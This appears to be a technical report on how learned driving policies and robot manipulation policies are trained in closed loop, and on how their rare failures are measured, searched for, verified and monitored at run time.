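| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to human |
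|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Combined objective | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

A failure is a collision or a departure from the road. The paper's headline result is that the combined objective led to 38% fewer failures on the hardest segments than closed-loop imitation, which trains in simulation but has no reward for safety. Compared with behavior cloning, the reduction was 55%. Over all segments, the combined policy did no better than closed-loop imitation, and it covered less distance. Slower driving may explain some of its advantage on hard segments, although reinforcement learning alone covered even less distance and failed more often.

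Other road users in the simulator repeated their recorded movements and could not react. The researchers examined 40 failures of the combined policy, and in 15 of them another vehicle had run into the car after the car left its recorded path. The same happened in 6 of 40 failures for closed-loop imitation. A real driver might have braked, so the failure rates probably include some false alarms, and more of them for the combined policy.

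Waymo has since extended this approach with simulated traffic that reacts to the car. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI* post adds that a learned critic helps supply the rewards and penalties, but it gives no failure rates to compare with those of 2022. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a network that generates matching camera and lidar data for events Waymo's fleet has never observed. The network builds on Genie 3, a model trained on a very large and varied set of videos.

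### Closed-loop training since 2025

A policy that drives from camera images needs a new set of images each time the car moves. Chitta and colleagues identify rendering these images as a major cost of training end-to-end systems in closed loop, where developers have to trade realism against expense. Developers can render the images from a scene reconstructed from a real drive, as in AlpaSim, or use a learned world model, a network that generates the next images from the previous ones and the car's action.

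Most recent methods start with imitation and then add practice. In *CLEAR* (2026), a model trained by imitation proposes a path and speed, and a second policy learns to adjust them through reinforcement learning. *DriveZero* (2026) avoids rendering by training a camera-based model to copy the planned paths of a teacher that was trained by reinforcement learning. This takes less compute, but the camera-based model never practises in closed loop, so developers still have to test separately whether it can correct its own errors.

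*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail what closed-loop practice improves. It used DAgger in reconstructed scenes to extend openpilot. In related work, openpilot's pass rate on simulated turns rose from 19% to 76%. The DAgger expert was a program that had the map and the human driver's path. When the policy strayed, the program computed a smooth two-to-three-second path back, but it never commanded the car to slow down.

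They tested the policy in 433 other scenes. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least four metres from its route:

| Version | Left road or route | Front collision | Other | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original openpilot | 132 | 38 | 77 | 247 |
| After training on human recordings | 56 | 15 | 20 | 91 |
| After closed-loop training | 16 | 15 | 4 | 35 |
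| Same, without the following-distance rule | 19 | 76 | 8 | 103 |

The original model could not receive a route, so its 247 failures don't show how well it keeps a lane on real roads. Comparing the second and third rows is fairer. Closed-loop practice removed most of the remaining steering failures but none of the front collisions. Avoiding those collisions depended on a hand-written rule that used openpilot's existing estimate of the vehicle ahead.

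Most of the improvement came from the corrections. Leaving them out lowered the average score by 0.117 on a scale from 0 to 1, to nearly its level before closed-loop training. Leaving out human recordings with artificially shifted positions lowered it by 0.063, so synthetic mistakes were still useful alongside real ones. Copying the human driver's recorded path in the training scenes made an earlier version worse, possibly because the recording describes a different position and moment in the traffic once the policy has left that path.

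Gao and colleagues used the 433 scenes to choose between versions, which may make the final result look slightly better than it is. However, a version of the policy also came third in a competition with hidden test scenes. The final training run took about one hour on a single graphics processor, and the whole process took about 34 hours, so computing time is a weak reason to skip this kind of practice.

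### Robots that learn from corrections and their own attempts

A robot arm can often practise on real objects, because a failed attempt to fold a shirt does little harm. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) learns from both this kind of practice and human takeovers like those in HG-DAgger.

A person marks each attempt as a success or failure. The reward is −1 for every time step, with a large extra penalty if the attempt fails. A second network learns to predict the total reward still to come, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining. The advantage of an action is then

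A = reward over the next N steps + prediction afterwards − prediction before.

Suppose the network predicts that a shirt will take another 200 steps, and 50 steps later predicts another 120. The advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = 30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If it had dropped the shirt and the new prediction were 260 steps, the advantage would be −110. Training labels each action "positive" or "negative" according to whether its advantage is above a threshold, and labels every human correction "positive". In use, the robot always receives the "positive" label, so it produces the kind of action that was associated with faster progress. This lets the policy learn from failed attempts without copying them.

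Practice more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for espresso making and for folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on most tasks. For box assembly, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Output per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

The team also tried to remove one known fault. They laid a T-shirt flat in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without any corrections or new demonstrations, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. This is good evidence that practice can remove a fault once somebody has found it and defined success strictly enough to exclude it, but weaker evidence about faults that nobody has thought to provoke.

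Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections alone would be enough, because taking over disrupts the task, and operators correct inconsistently and can't easily teach the robot to work faster. The full method still needs people to judge the attempts and reset the scene. That is manageable for shirts but much more expensive for anything that breaks. Other developers are adopting the method. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts it to a humanoid for shops that runs on a different robot model.

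The robot can do all of this practice on the developer's premises before a customer receives it. The practice reveals slips, missed grasps and failed recoveries on real objects, without the errors a simulator would introduce. But it won't show how the robot handles a customer's lighting or stock unless the developer reproduces them.

### What can a simulator hide?

In the *Lao Siji* experiments, the simulator failed to reward good driving. Making the car stop and wait exactly where the human driver had, and for just as long, did not measurably improve its score. The scoring ignores traffic lights, and if the car sets off slightly late, the replayed vehicle behind may drive into it. A developer who relied on such a score could release a car that handles junctions badly, or reject a change that made it safer.

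Reactive traffic solves part of this problem but introduces another, because the simulated drivers are also models. If they always make room for a car that cuts in, a policy can learn to rely on other drivers yielding. Waymo's 2022 policy and ChauffeurNet also received lists or drawings of the surrounding vehicles instead of camera images, so their simulations could not reveal a failure to detect a pedestrian.

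Learned world models can produce realistic images, but they are weakest on the dangerous events that matter most. *ReSim* (2025) notes that collecting a wide range of hazardous driving in the real world is infeasible, and adds data from a conventional simulator to fill the gap. A world model trained on few collisions may show a vehicle fading away or moving aside when the policy drives at it. The policy would then learn that the manoeuvre was safe.

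Testing a policy in the simulator it was trained in can miss failures caused by the simulator's own errors. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports better safety and compliance with traffic rules after reinforcement learning in a world model, based on closed-loop simulations of new scenes. *X-World 1.6* (2026) reports improvements on real roads, based only on the impressions of the company's own testers. A simple check is to test the policy in a second simulator built by someone else. The *Lao Siji* policy's score on HUGSIM, where it had not trained, rose from 0.182 to 0.460, which matched the best models tested but was less than half of the maximum.

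Waymo runs far more simulation than any of these research teams, and it still says full autonomy reveals situations that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". A developer with a weaker simulator has even more reason to follow simulation with closed-track tests.

### Does adding a reward bring back the design problem?

Adding a reward to imitation brings back part of the difficulty of designing rewards. Because imitation supplies most of the driving style, Lu and colleagues could use a reward with only two terms, far simpler than the rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked. But they still had to choose the one-metre margins, the balance between the two terms and the weight of imitation. Their policy also covered less distance than the human drivers. When they added a small reward for progress, the policy drove further without becoming much less safe, but a large one made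 it worse.

Developers tend to add reward terms as they find more behavior to discourage. The reinforcement stage in *Apollo World* (2026) penalizes collisions, insufficient clearance, crossings into occupied space, deviation from recorded motion and inefficient progress. It also keeps two imitation terms, with weights of 0.5 and 0.1. A mistake in any of these weights can change how the car trades one goal against another.

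The laundry robot's reward looks simpler, but it still weighs failure against time. Suppose the penalty for failure equals 1,000 time steps, or 20 seconds at the robot's 50 steps a second. A shortcut that saves 20 steps would then increase the expected reward if it raised the chance of failure by less than 2 percentage points. This may be sensible for towels and unacceptable for glasses, but the formula penalizes a crooked fold and a broken cup equally.

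A developer who uses no reward in training can still introduce one by designing for the benchmark's score. AlpaSim penalizes slow driving, so the *Lao Siji* team added rules to stop the car from falling behind. In 31 of the 35 front collisions where the team could compare the timing, the car was ahead of the human driver, typically by two seconds. The team suspects that these rules contributed but did not test this separately.

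Keeping an imitation term in the training objective limits the damage a bad reward can do in ordinary situations. For example, it penalizes a policy that drives in circles to collect points, because human drivers don't do that. This protection is weakest where demonstrations are scarce, so a faulty reward is most likely to cause trouble in the rare situations it was supposed to cover. To find the fault, a developer has to create those situations deliberately.

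## How can rare failures be measured or found before release?

Engineers can measure how often a policy fails by testing it repeatedly. This works well for common failures, but the number of trials needed soon becomes impractical as failures get rarer. To reduce the number of real trials, engineers can add simulated ones or search for situations that make the policy fail.

### How much does a clean record prove?

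Suppose a robot arm puts 50 cups on a shelf without a mistake, and has the same unknown probability p of failing each time. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

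For the 50 cups, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 6%. A robot that handles 1,000 cups a day could succeed in all 50 trials and still drop 60 cups on its first day. Showing that it fails at most once in 1,000 attempts takes 3,000 trials without a failure, or 100 hours at two minutes each. If it fails once, the total needed rises to about 4,700 trials.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report. The US average at the time was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

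Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes even longer. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites an estimate of 6.62 billion test kilometres for a motorway with one fatal crash every 662 million kilometres. Human drivers would have about ten fatal crashes over that distance. A test fleet that was only as safe would have about a 3% chance of having four or fewer, so a result that low would suggest the fleet is safer.

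Measuring the rate of less serious events takes far less driving. If human drivers have a certain kind of minor crash once every million miles, three million miles without one are enough. But a low rate of minor crashes is only indirect evidence about deaths, which may have different causes.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the work the policy will do later. Fifty trials with a cup in the same spot under the same lamp are closer to one trial repeated 50 times than to 50 independent trials. The robot models that scored over 90% on the LIBERO benchmark and then failed when the objects were moved had been through many trials, but those trials were too similar.

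### What happens to the evidence after an update?

Strictly speaking, 275 million clean miles are evidence only about the software version that drove them. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week in late 2025. At that rate, it would have needed more than two and a half years to drive that far without a software change. Yet the update meant to fix the school-bus failures came less than three months after the release that caused them.

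Developers can keep some of their earlier evidence after each update. If they change one hand-written rule, they may be able to show that the car behaves exactly as before wherever the rule doesn't apply. Showing this is much harder after retraining a network, because a small change to its internal numbers can affect its output in any situation, as the *Continual Drive* experiments showed.

Comparing the old and new versions on the same scenes helps, but the rule of three applies here too. Suppose a developer runs both versions through 10,000 randomly chosen one-mile drives in simulation and the new one never does worse. It could still do worse on up to 0.03% of such drives. This test would probably miss a fault that affects one mile in 50,000, which a fleet driving two million miles each week would encounter about 40 times.

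### How many trials do robot researchers run?

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) write in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that researchers typically compare manipulation policies using only 20 to 30 real trials, too few for statistically significant conclusions. If two policies have true success rates of 50% and 70%, an experiment with 20 trials of each will detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% with 80% probability takes nearly 400 trials per policy.

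Some papers don't give readers enough information to do this calculation. Of the 113 papers on multi-fingered hands that Abuelsamen reviewed, only 70 state how many trials a reported success rate is based on. Ninety-eight state what counts as success, but no two use the same criterion. One paper requires the hand to hold an object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires half a second in simulation.

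*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) set a higher standard for testing. It compared policies trained from scratch on a single task with diffusion policies trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks, then trained further on individual tasks. The study included 1,800 real trials, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. In simulation, each combination usually had 200 trials. The real trials were randomized and blind, so knowing which policy was in control could not influence the results.

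Broad training helped most when conditions changed. On 16 simulated tasks from the broad training, the further-trained model was clearly better than the single-task policy on 3 under normal conditions and on 10 under altered conditions. On the real robot, it was clearly better on two of three tasks under normal conditions and two of five under altered ones. The further-trained model also needed fewer demonstrations to learn new tasks.

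The large number of trials also exposed a strange failure. When asked to turn a cup upside down in simulation, the further-trained model succeeded only 33.5% of the time. In 89 of 200 runs, the robot never left its starting position. This didn't happen under the altered conditions, so a team that tested only those would have missed it.

Even with 50 trials, a success rate of 50% has a 95% interval that extends about 14 percentage points either way. With 200 trials, the interval is half as wide. The team made the tasks hard enough for success rates of around 50%, because differences between policies are easiest to see there. The study is therefore good evidence about which training method works better, but it wasn't designed to find a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts. Its intervals also cover only the particular trained copies, not the variation between training runs.

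### Using a few real trials to correct many simulated ones

Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, but a simulator can be consistently wrong in one direction, for example if its objects are easier to grip than real ones. Running more simulations doesn't remove this bias. Badithela and colleagues correct for it with SureSim, a method that applies a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference.

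They draw n + N environments at random, where an environment is a particular object in a particular setting. They simulate all of them and also run the real robot in n of them. If f is the simulated score and Y the real score, the estimate of the robot's average real score is

(1/(n + N)) × Σ f over all n + N environments + (1/n) × Σ (Y − f) over the n environments tested both ways.

The estimate is the average simulated score plus a correction for the simulator's error, which the researchers measure by comparing real and simulated scores in the same environments. Suppose the robot averages 0.60 in 60 real environments and 0.70 in simulations of those 60, while its average over all the simulations is 0.68. The correction is −0.10, so the estimate is 0.58. A biased simulator doesn't bias the estimate, provided the researchers chose the 60 environments at random.

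Simulation makes the estimate more precise only if the differences Y − f vary less than the real scores do. Since

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(Y, f),

this requires the covariance of the real and simulated scores to be more than half the variance of the simulated ones. If real and simulated scores are equally spread out, their correlation must be above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested this with toy kitchen items on a real robot arm. They measured how well one policy, trained to pick up only a tomato, handled other objects. Across 60 objects, each scored over five real runs, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Reaching that width took over 25% fewer hardware trials than real testing alone would have needed. For a version of Physical Intelligence's π0 with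 a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%.

In another test of π0, the correlation between simulated and real scores was about −0.05, and simulation didn't help. The researchers had limited this test to three starting positions from which the robot did well with most objects, so the real scores varied little and the simulator could not predict the remaining differences.

That result is discouraging for finding rare failures, because a policy nearly ready for release should succeed almost every time. If it fails once in 1,000 attempts, 60 real trials will probably contain no failures to compare with the simulated ones. Even if simulation and reality agree in all 60 trials, by the rule of three they could still disagree in up to 5% of cases. SureSim is therefore more useful for measuring an average success rate than for proving that failures are very rare.

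A simulator can also rank policies correctly without predicting individual trials. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, reconstructed a robot's workspace from phone scans and modelled soft objects from videos of people handling them. Across several imitation-trained policies, simulated success rates closely tracked real ones for packing a plush toy, threading a rope through a clip and pushing a T-shaped block. This is enough to choose the best of several policies, but SureSim needs the simulator to predict which objects and positions cause failures, which Badithela and colleagues describe as extremely challenging.

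### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes a simulator produce dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality, then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the real probability of situation x and q(x) is its probability in the simulator, each failure counts with weight p(x)/q(x):

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the runs that fail.

Suppose another car cuts in very close in one of every 1,000 lane changes, and the policy crashes in 10% of those cases and in no others. The true rate is one crash per 10,000 lane changes, so 1,000 ordinary simulations would most likely show none. If engineers instead make the other car cut in very close in half of the 1,000 simulations, about 50 will end in a crash. Each crash is then weighted by the real frequency of close cut-ins divided by the simulated frequency, or 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated crash rate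 is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. Its typical error is about 14%, and ordinary sampling would need about 530,000 runs to be as accurate.

The method can fail badly if engineers are wrong about which situations are dangerous. In this example, the other 500 runs represent 99.9% of real lane changes, so a single crash among them would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate from 0.0001 to 0.0021. If such crashes are too rare to appear in those 500 runs, the estimate will look precise but be far too low.

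The estimate also depends on p(x). If close cut-ins are twice as common as the engineers assumed, so are the crashes they cause. Badithela and colleagues note that researchers have used importance sampling to put statistical limits on the risk of a self-driving policy, but that these limits may be biased because the real distribution of environments is hard to model.

### Adaptive stress testing

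Adaptive stress testing searches for a likely way for a system to fail, without requiring engineers to guess which situations are dangerous. Researchers developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance systems and later applied it to cars. It uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that controls the car's surroundings instead of the car. At each step, the agent chooses a disturbance, such as noise in a sensor reading or a change in a pedestrian's speed. Its reward is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.

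Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward reflects the probability of the whole sequence of disturbances. Suppose a pedestrian hesitates twice, with a probability of one in ten each time, and the car hits them. The log-probability of that sequence is about −4.6. If the pedestrian instead sprints into the side of the car, which might have a probability of one in a million, the log-probability is about −13.8. Training therefore steers the learner towards the hesitation, which is also the more useful case for an engineer to fix.

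A search that finds a crash doesn't give the overall failure rate, because many other sequences may also end in one. If the search finds no crash, that is weak evidence of safety, since the learner may have got stuck.

Other methods alter the movements of surrounding vehicles until the policy crashes. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) lists AdvSim, KING and *Learning to Collide* among them, and notes that they generally don't produce photorealistic training images from real scenes. A search also has to exclude crashes that no driver could avoid, or engineers will spend their time on failures they can't fix.

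### Staged emergencies

Engineers can test a driving policy's perception and decisions together by staging emergencies in realistic images. In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2025) adapted the collision-avoidance tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. They used a neural network to reconstruct 14 recorded drives, then added another vehicle that was standing in the lane, coming head-on or crossing from the side. If the policy carried on as before, the car would crash after about four seconds. They ran each scenario 100 times with small variations.

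They tested two well-known end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD. They also tested a simple rule that used UniAD's own list of detected objects and braked when something was within two seconds' travel in a corridor ahead of the car. These are the collision rates:

| Planner | Stationary | Head-on | Side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network alone | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% |
| UniAD with path correction | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% |
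| VAD, network alone | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% |
| VAD with path correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Simple braking rule | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |

The path correction is a separate program that moves the planned path away from detected objects. UniAD normally includes it, and the researchers added a version to VAD.

The braking rule shows that UniAD usually detected the stationary vehicle but didn't act on it. At 5 to 15 metres, it detected the vehicle 97% of the time, so unrealistic images are unlikely to explain most of these collisions. Ljungbergh and colleagues attribute the collisions to the difference between ordinary recorded driving and emergencies. The path correction sometimes made things worse by steering the car into the other vehicle.

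Braking can't prevent a head-on collision, but it can reduce the damage. The benchmark gives 5 points for avoiding a collision and up to 4 otherwise, depending on how much the car reduced the impact speed. The braking rule averaged 2.65 points, compared with 0.73 for UniAD's network alone, even though the car using the rule hit every vehicle that came from the front or side.

UniAD and VAD date from 2023, but NavSafe-∞, a benchmark that Bao, Ruan and colleagues published in 2026, also shows a gap between learned and rule-based driving. Its main result, as cited in Gao and colleagues' study of turns, is that the best of 20 learned policies handled 62% of the events, compared with 81% for a rule-based planner. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) describes the benchmark as 280 safety-related scenarios in 28 categories, all derived from real drives.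 The paper reports a success rate of 29.4% for a planner called ReCogDrive-IL, and 31.1% after adding a component that judges the quality of its plans.

Each NavSafe-∞ event, as *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes it, starts with the car following the recorded drive for two seconds. The policy then takes over until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. Surrounding traffic reacts to the car to some extent. Every policy faces the same random variations, which Bao and colleagues fixed in advance, so nobody can choose a favourable set afterwards.

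No learned policy in the comparison came close to handling all the events. But the 19-point gap doesn't prove that hand-written rules are safer on the road. Rule-based planners in simulators often receive the exact positions of other vehicles, and if this one did, part of the gap comes from perception.

### Does repairing a found failure make the car safer?

Designing emergencies by hand is slow, and *Gen-NCAP* proposes using a generative model to create them. Theocharous and colleagues instead wrote a program that takes an ordinary recorded drive, chooses a vehicle from the scene and calculates a path that would make it collide with the car. The program accepts an emergency only if it can also calculate a safe response by braking or steering. From 53 drives, it found a feasible collision path in 979 of 1,060 attempts. After selecting a varied subset and removing those with poor images or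 other faults, the researchers kept 188 emergencies, each of which took about 20 minutes of computing.

They trained two planners further on 100 of these, then tested them on NeuroNCAP. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, even though its open-loop error rose. UniAD's collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%, although its open-loop error on new emergencies had dropped from 16.8 metres to 2.0 metres. A developer who relied on open-loop results would have wrongly concluded that the training helped UniAD more than SparseDrive.

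SparseDrive's improvement may look larger than it is because the researchers chose the version that did best in closed loop, which came after two of five passes through the training data. The new training also made SparseDrive's plans differ more from human driving in ordinary scenes, where the error after three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres.

More seriously, an emergency stops being an independent test once engineers have trained on it. NeuroNCAP reconstructs its scenes with different software from that used for the training scenes, which gives some protection against memorizing how the images look. But both sets show vehicles on collision courses in scenes from the same dataset, nuScenes. A lower collision rate in those cases doesn't show how SparseDrive would respond to a mattress on the road or a child behind a van.

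### Red teaming robot arms

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. For a robot arm, testers might dim the lights, knock the camera or ask for an unusual grasp. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) systematically tested seven policies this way, each trained on 100 demonstrations per task. They varied the lighting and camera angle at three levels of severity, and checked whether the robot used the correct part of an object.

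The best policy grasped the correct part in 80% of trials under normal conditions, 55% with a severe change of camera angle, and 15% with a severe change of lighting. When two policies had to flip part of an object, such as a switch, they succeeded in 85% and 79% of trials under normal lighting. Under the most severe lighting, one succeeded in 83% and the other in 11%, a difference that was almost undetectable in the normal test.

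Xu and colleagues also recorded the stage at which each attempt failed. Nearly all the policies failed at putting a peg in a hole, and the five vision-language-action models completed the task in only 0–3% of trials. OpenVLA-OFT lined up the peg in 19% of trials, whereas π0.5 never did. When the researchers replaced π0.5's image-processing network with one that preserves more detail, and left the rest of the model unchanged, it lined up the peg in 32% of trials. Knowing the stage helped them find a repair that they would not have inferred from the overall success rate.

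Testing one change at a time can still miss failures that occur only when two changes combine, such as dim light and a shiny cup. Seven factors at five levels each give 78,125 combinations, and testing them all at one minute each would take 54 days. Simulation can shorten the testing time. Badithela and colleagues also describe predictive red teaming, which estimates whether a policy will succeed in a new environment without running it there. Its predictions of which changes are most harmful have matched real tests well. Engineers could use these predictions to choose which combinations to try on the robot, though a predictor that ranks common problems well may still miss a rare one.

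### Can engineers prove what happens between the tests?

Tests in fog cover only the densities that engineers choose. Ghalan and colleagues tried to cover the densities in between with formal verification, which calculates a guarantee for a whole range of inputs instead of testing them one by one. They applied it to small networks that steer a car from camera images in the CARLA simulator.

At many points along a route, they rendered the same view in clear weather and in fog, at night or in low sun. They then defined a continuous range of images between the two:

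image(s) = clear image + s × (disturbed image − clear image), with s between 0 and 1.

A method called bound propagation calculates how far the steering can change over this range. For example, suppose the first unit of a tiny network computes h = max(0, 2s − 1) and the steering output is 0.1 − 0.3h. If s lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then h lies between 0 and 0.2, and the steering lies between 0.04 and 0.10. The same calculation works through many layers, although the calculated range tends to become wider than the true one. Ghalan and colleagues kept it narrow by dividing s into 16 intervals and treating each separately.

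They also needed to know how much steering error the car could tolerate. For small angles, a constant error moves the car sideways by

distance = speed² × time² × steering error (in radians) / (2 × wheelbase).

The car had 67 centimetres to spare on each side and drove at 20 mph. At that speed, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees would use up the space in 1.85 seconds. The researchers chose that time to fit the highway drives and kept it for the second road. The method certified a network if the disturbance could never change its average steering along the route by more than the 0.84-degree limit.

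Excluding clear weather, the calculation agreed with simulated driving in 10 of the 12 combinations of network, road and disturbance. In the other two, a network stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but the method did not certify it. The calculation allows the fog's thickness to vary from point to point in whatever pattern is worst for the steering, whereas the simulated fog was uniform.

One network was trained only in clear weather. On the second road, its calculated steering change was 37% of the limit in full-strength low sun but 187% at 60% strength. Ghalan and colleagues present this as a failure hidden between the test conditions. However, the car also left its lane on every lap at full strength, which weakens the evidence. The method gave the right verdict on this network, but its calculation for full-strength sun missed a real failure. The researchers have not yet driven the network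 at intermediate strengths to check the predictions there.

The guarantee covers blended images, and real fog at half density may look different from a half-and-half blend. The researchers had first tried a standard fog formula, which reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted much more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. They couldn't include rain because blending two fixed images can't reproduce its random streaks. Their largest network had about 102,000 units, far fewer than a commercial driving model, and the networks controlled only the steering. Each calculation took a few minutes, so for small networks the method could quickly supplement simulated driving, but not replace it.

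### How often would a found failure happen on the road?

A search can find only failures that the simulator can reproduce. NeuroNCAP can't render pedestrians realistically, so no search within it will reveal that a policy ignores them. A search that varies only the positions of other vehicles won't reveal that a car drives into flooded lanes. Engineers can add floods after reading about one, but by then a car in service has usually already driven into one.

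When a search does find a failure, its frequency in service depends on how often the situation arises:

failures per mile = Σ (encounters with a situation per mile × probability of failing in it), summed over all situations.

The best learned policy on NavSafe-∞ failed 38% of the events. If a car met such an event once every 100,000 miles, it would fail about once every 260,000 miles. If it met one every 10 million miles, it would fail about once every 26 million. The benchmark score would be the same in both cases, because it gives every event equal weight, however common the event is on the road.

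Developers can estimate how often a situation arises from fleet records or, for a robot arm, from data collected in a customer's warehouse. The rarest situations may not appear in the data at all. By the rule of three, an event that never appears in 10 million miles of recordings could still happen as often as once every 3.3 million miles, or about every 12 days in a fleet that drives two million miles a week.

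The driving policy also affects how often a car encounters risky situations. Other drivers cut in more often when the car leaves large gaps, and abrupt braking causes more near misses behind it. Frequencies that engineers measured with human drivers or earlier software may therefore be wrong for the new version.

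## Can a car or robot detect its own failure in time?

Tests before release will miss some failures, so developers can add a runtime monitor, a separate check on the policy while it runs. The monitor scores how unusual or risky the current situation or behavior looks. If the score crosses a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, which triggers a fallback such as stopping or calling a person. When a cup starts to slip from a gripper, all of this has to happen before it hits the floor. Much of the recent research on monitors uses robot arms.

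### Setting a threshold from successful runs

A low threshold produces many false alarms, and a high one misses failures. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can set the threshold from successful runs alone. Huang and colleagues used a simple form of it for their surgical robot policies. For each task, they collected 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the highest score reached in any of them. If a new successful run takes place under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the new run has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a false alarm.

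More generally, to keep the false-alarm rate at or below α with N successful runs, engineers sort the peaks from lowest to highest and use the one in position

⌈(N + 1) × (1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 19 and α = 0.05, this is the 19th peak. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 successful runs, because with fewer the formula gives a position higher than N.

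The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it, so developers have to measure separately how many failures the monitor detects. The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of 19 runs the engineers might have collected, and about one set in seven (0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%) gives a threshold with a false-alarm rate above 10%.

The threshold can also vary during a run. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sets it at each moment by adding a margin to the average score of successful runs at that moment. If scores normally rise when the gripper closes, the threshold rises then too, and can stay lower for the rest of the run. This works poorly when runs differ a lot in length, because the same moment can fall in different stages of the task. For that reason, *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues,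 2026) uses constant thresholds.

All these guarantees assume that the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same conditions. If a warehouse changes its lamps, every camera image may look slightly unusual, and far more than 5% of successful runs may set off false alarms. Retraining the policy can also change the scores, so engineers need to recalibrate after an update. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) calls calibration under changed conditions an open problem and notes that detectors that read a policy's internal features lose accuracy with clutter, new lighting, new objects or reworded instructions. Distribution shift therefore weakens the guarantee under the same changes that make the policy likely to fail.

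### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Collecting failures to train a monitor is slow, and the failures vary widely. When Xu and colleagues had one policy put a square on a peg, it sometimes failed to pick up the square, dropped it or left it tilted on the peg. Their method, FAIL-Detect, needs no examples of failure. In its best version, a network learns to turn observations from successful runs into what looks like random noise centred on zero. Each observation's score is its squared distance from zero after this conversion, so familiar observations score low and unfamiliar ones score higher. In two dimensions, a point at (1, 1) would score 2 and a point at (4, 3) would score 25.

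However, an unfamiliar situation doesn't always lead to failure. Xu and colleagues gave a towel-folding robot a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, neither of which was in its training data. The robot usually failed but sometimes folded the towel.

In its developers' tests, FAIL-Detect found failures faster and more accurately than earlier methods. Later comparisons gave mixed results. *REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. Guessing gives 50%. On the same ten simulated tasks, FAIL-Detect's score had a balanced accuracy of 86% with Physical Intelligence's π0 model but only 53% with OpenVLA. Liu and colleagues were testing it against their own method, but the gap between the two models suggests that developers can't assume a monitor that works well with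 one model will work equally well with another.

### Learning from failed runs

A vision-language-action model handles many tasks, so it may manage an unfamiliar one. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a detector on both successful and failed runs. It reads the features in the model's last layer, just before the model turns them into actions. They found that these features tend to move into the same region when the robot is failing, even on different tasks. A small network learns to recognize that region and adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

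Across four simulated combinations of model and benchmark, the two versions of SAFE gave a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one 81% and 82% of the time on tasks they had trained on. On new tasks, they did so 78% and 77% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative.

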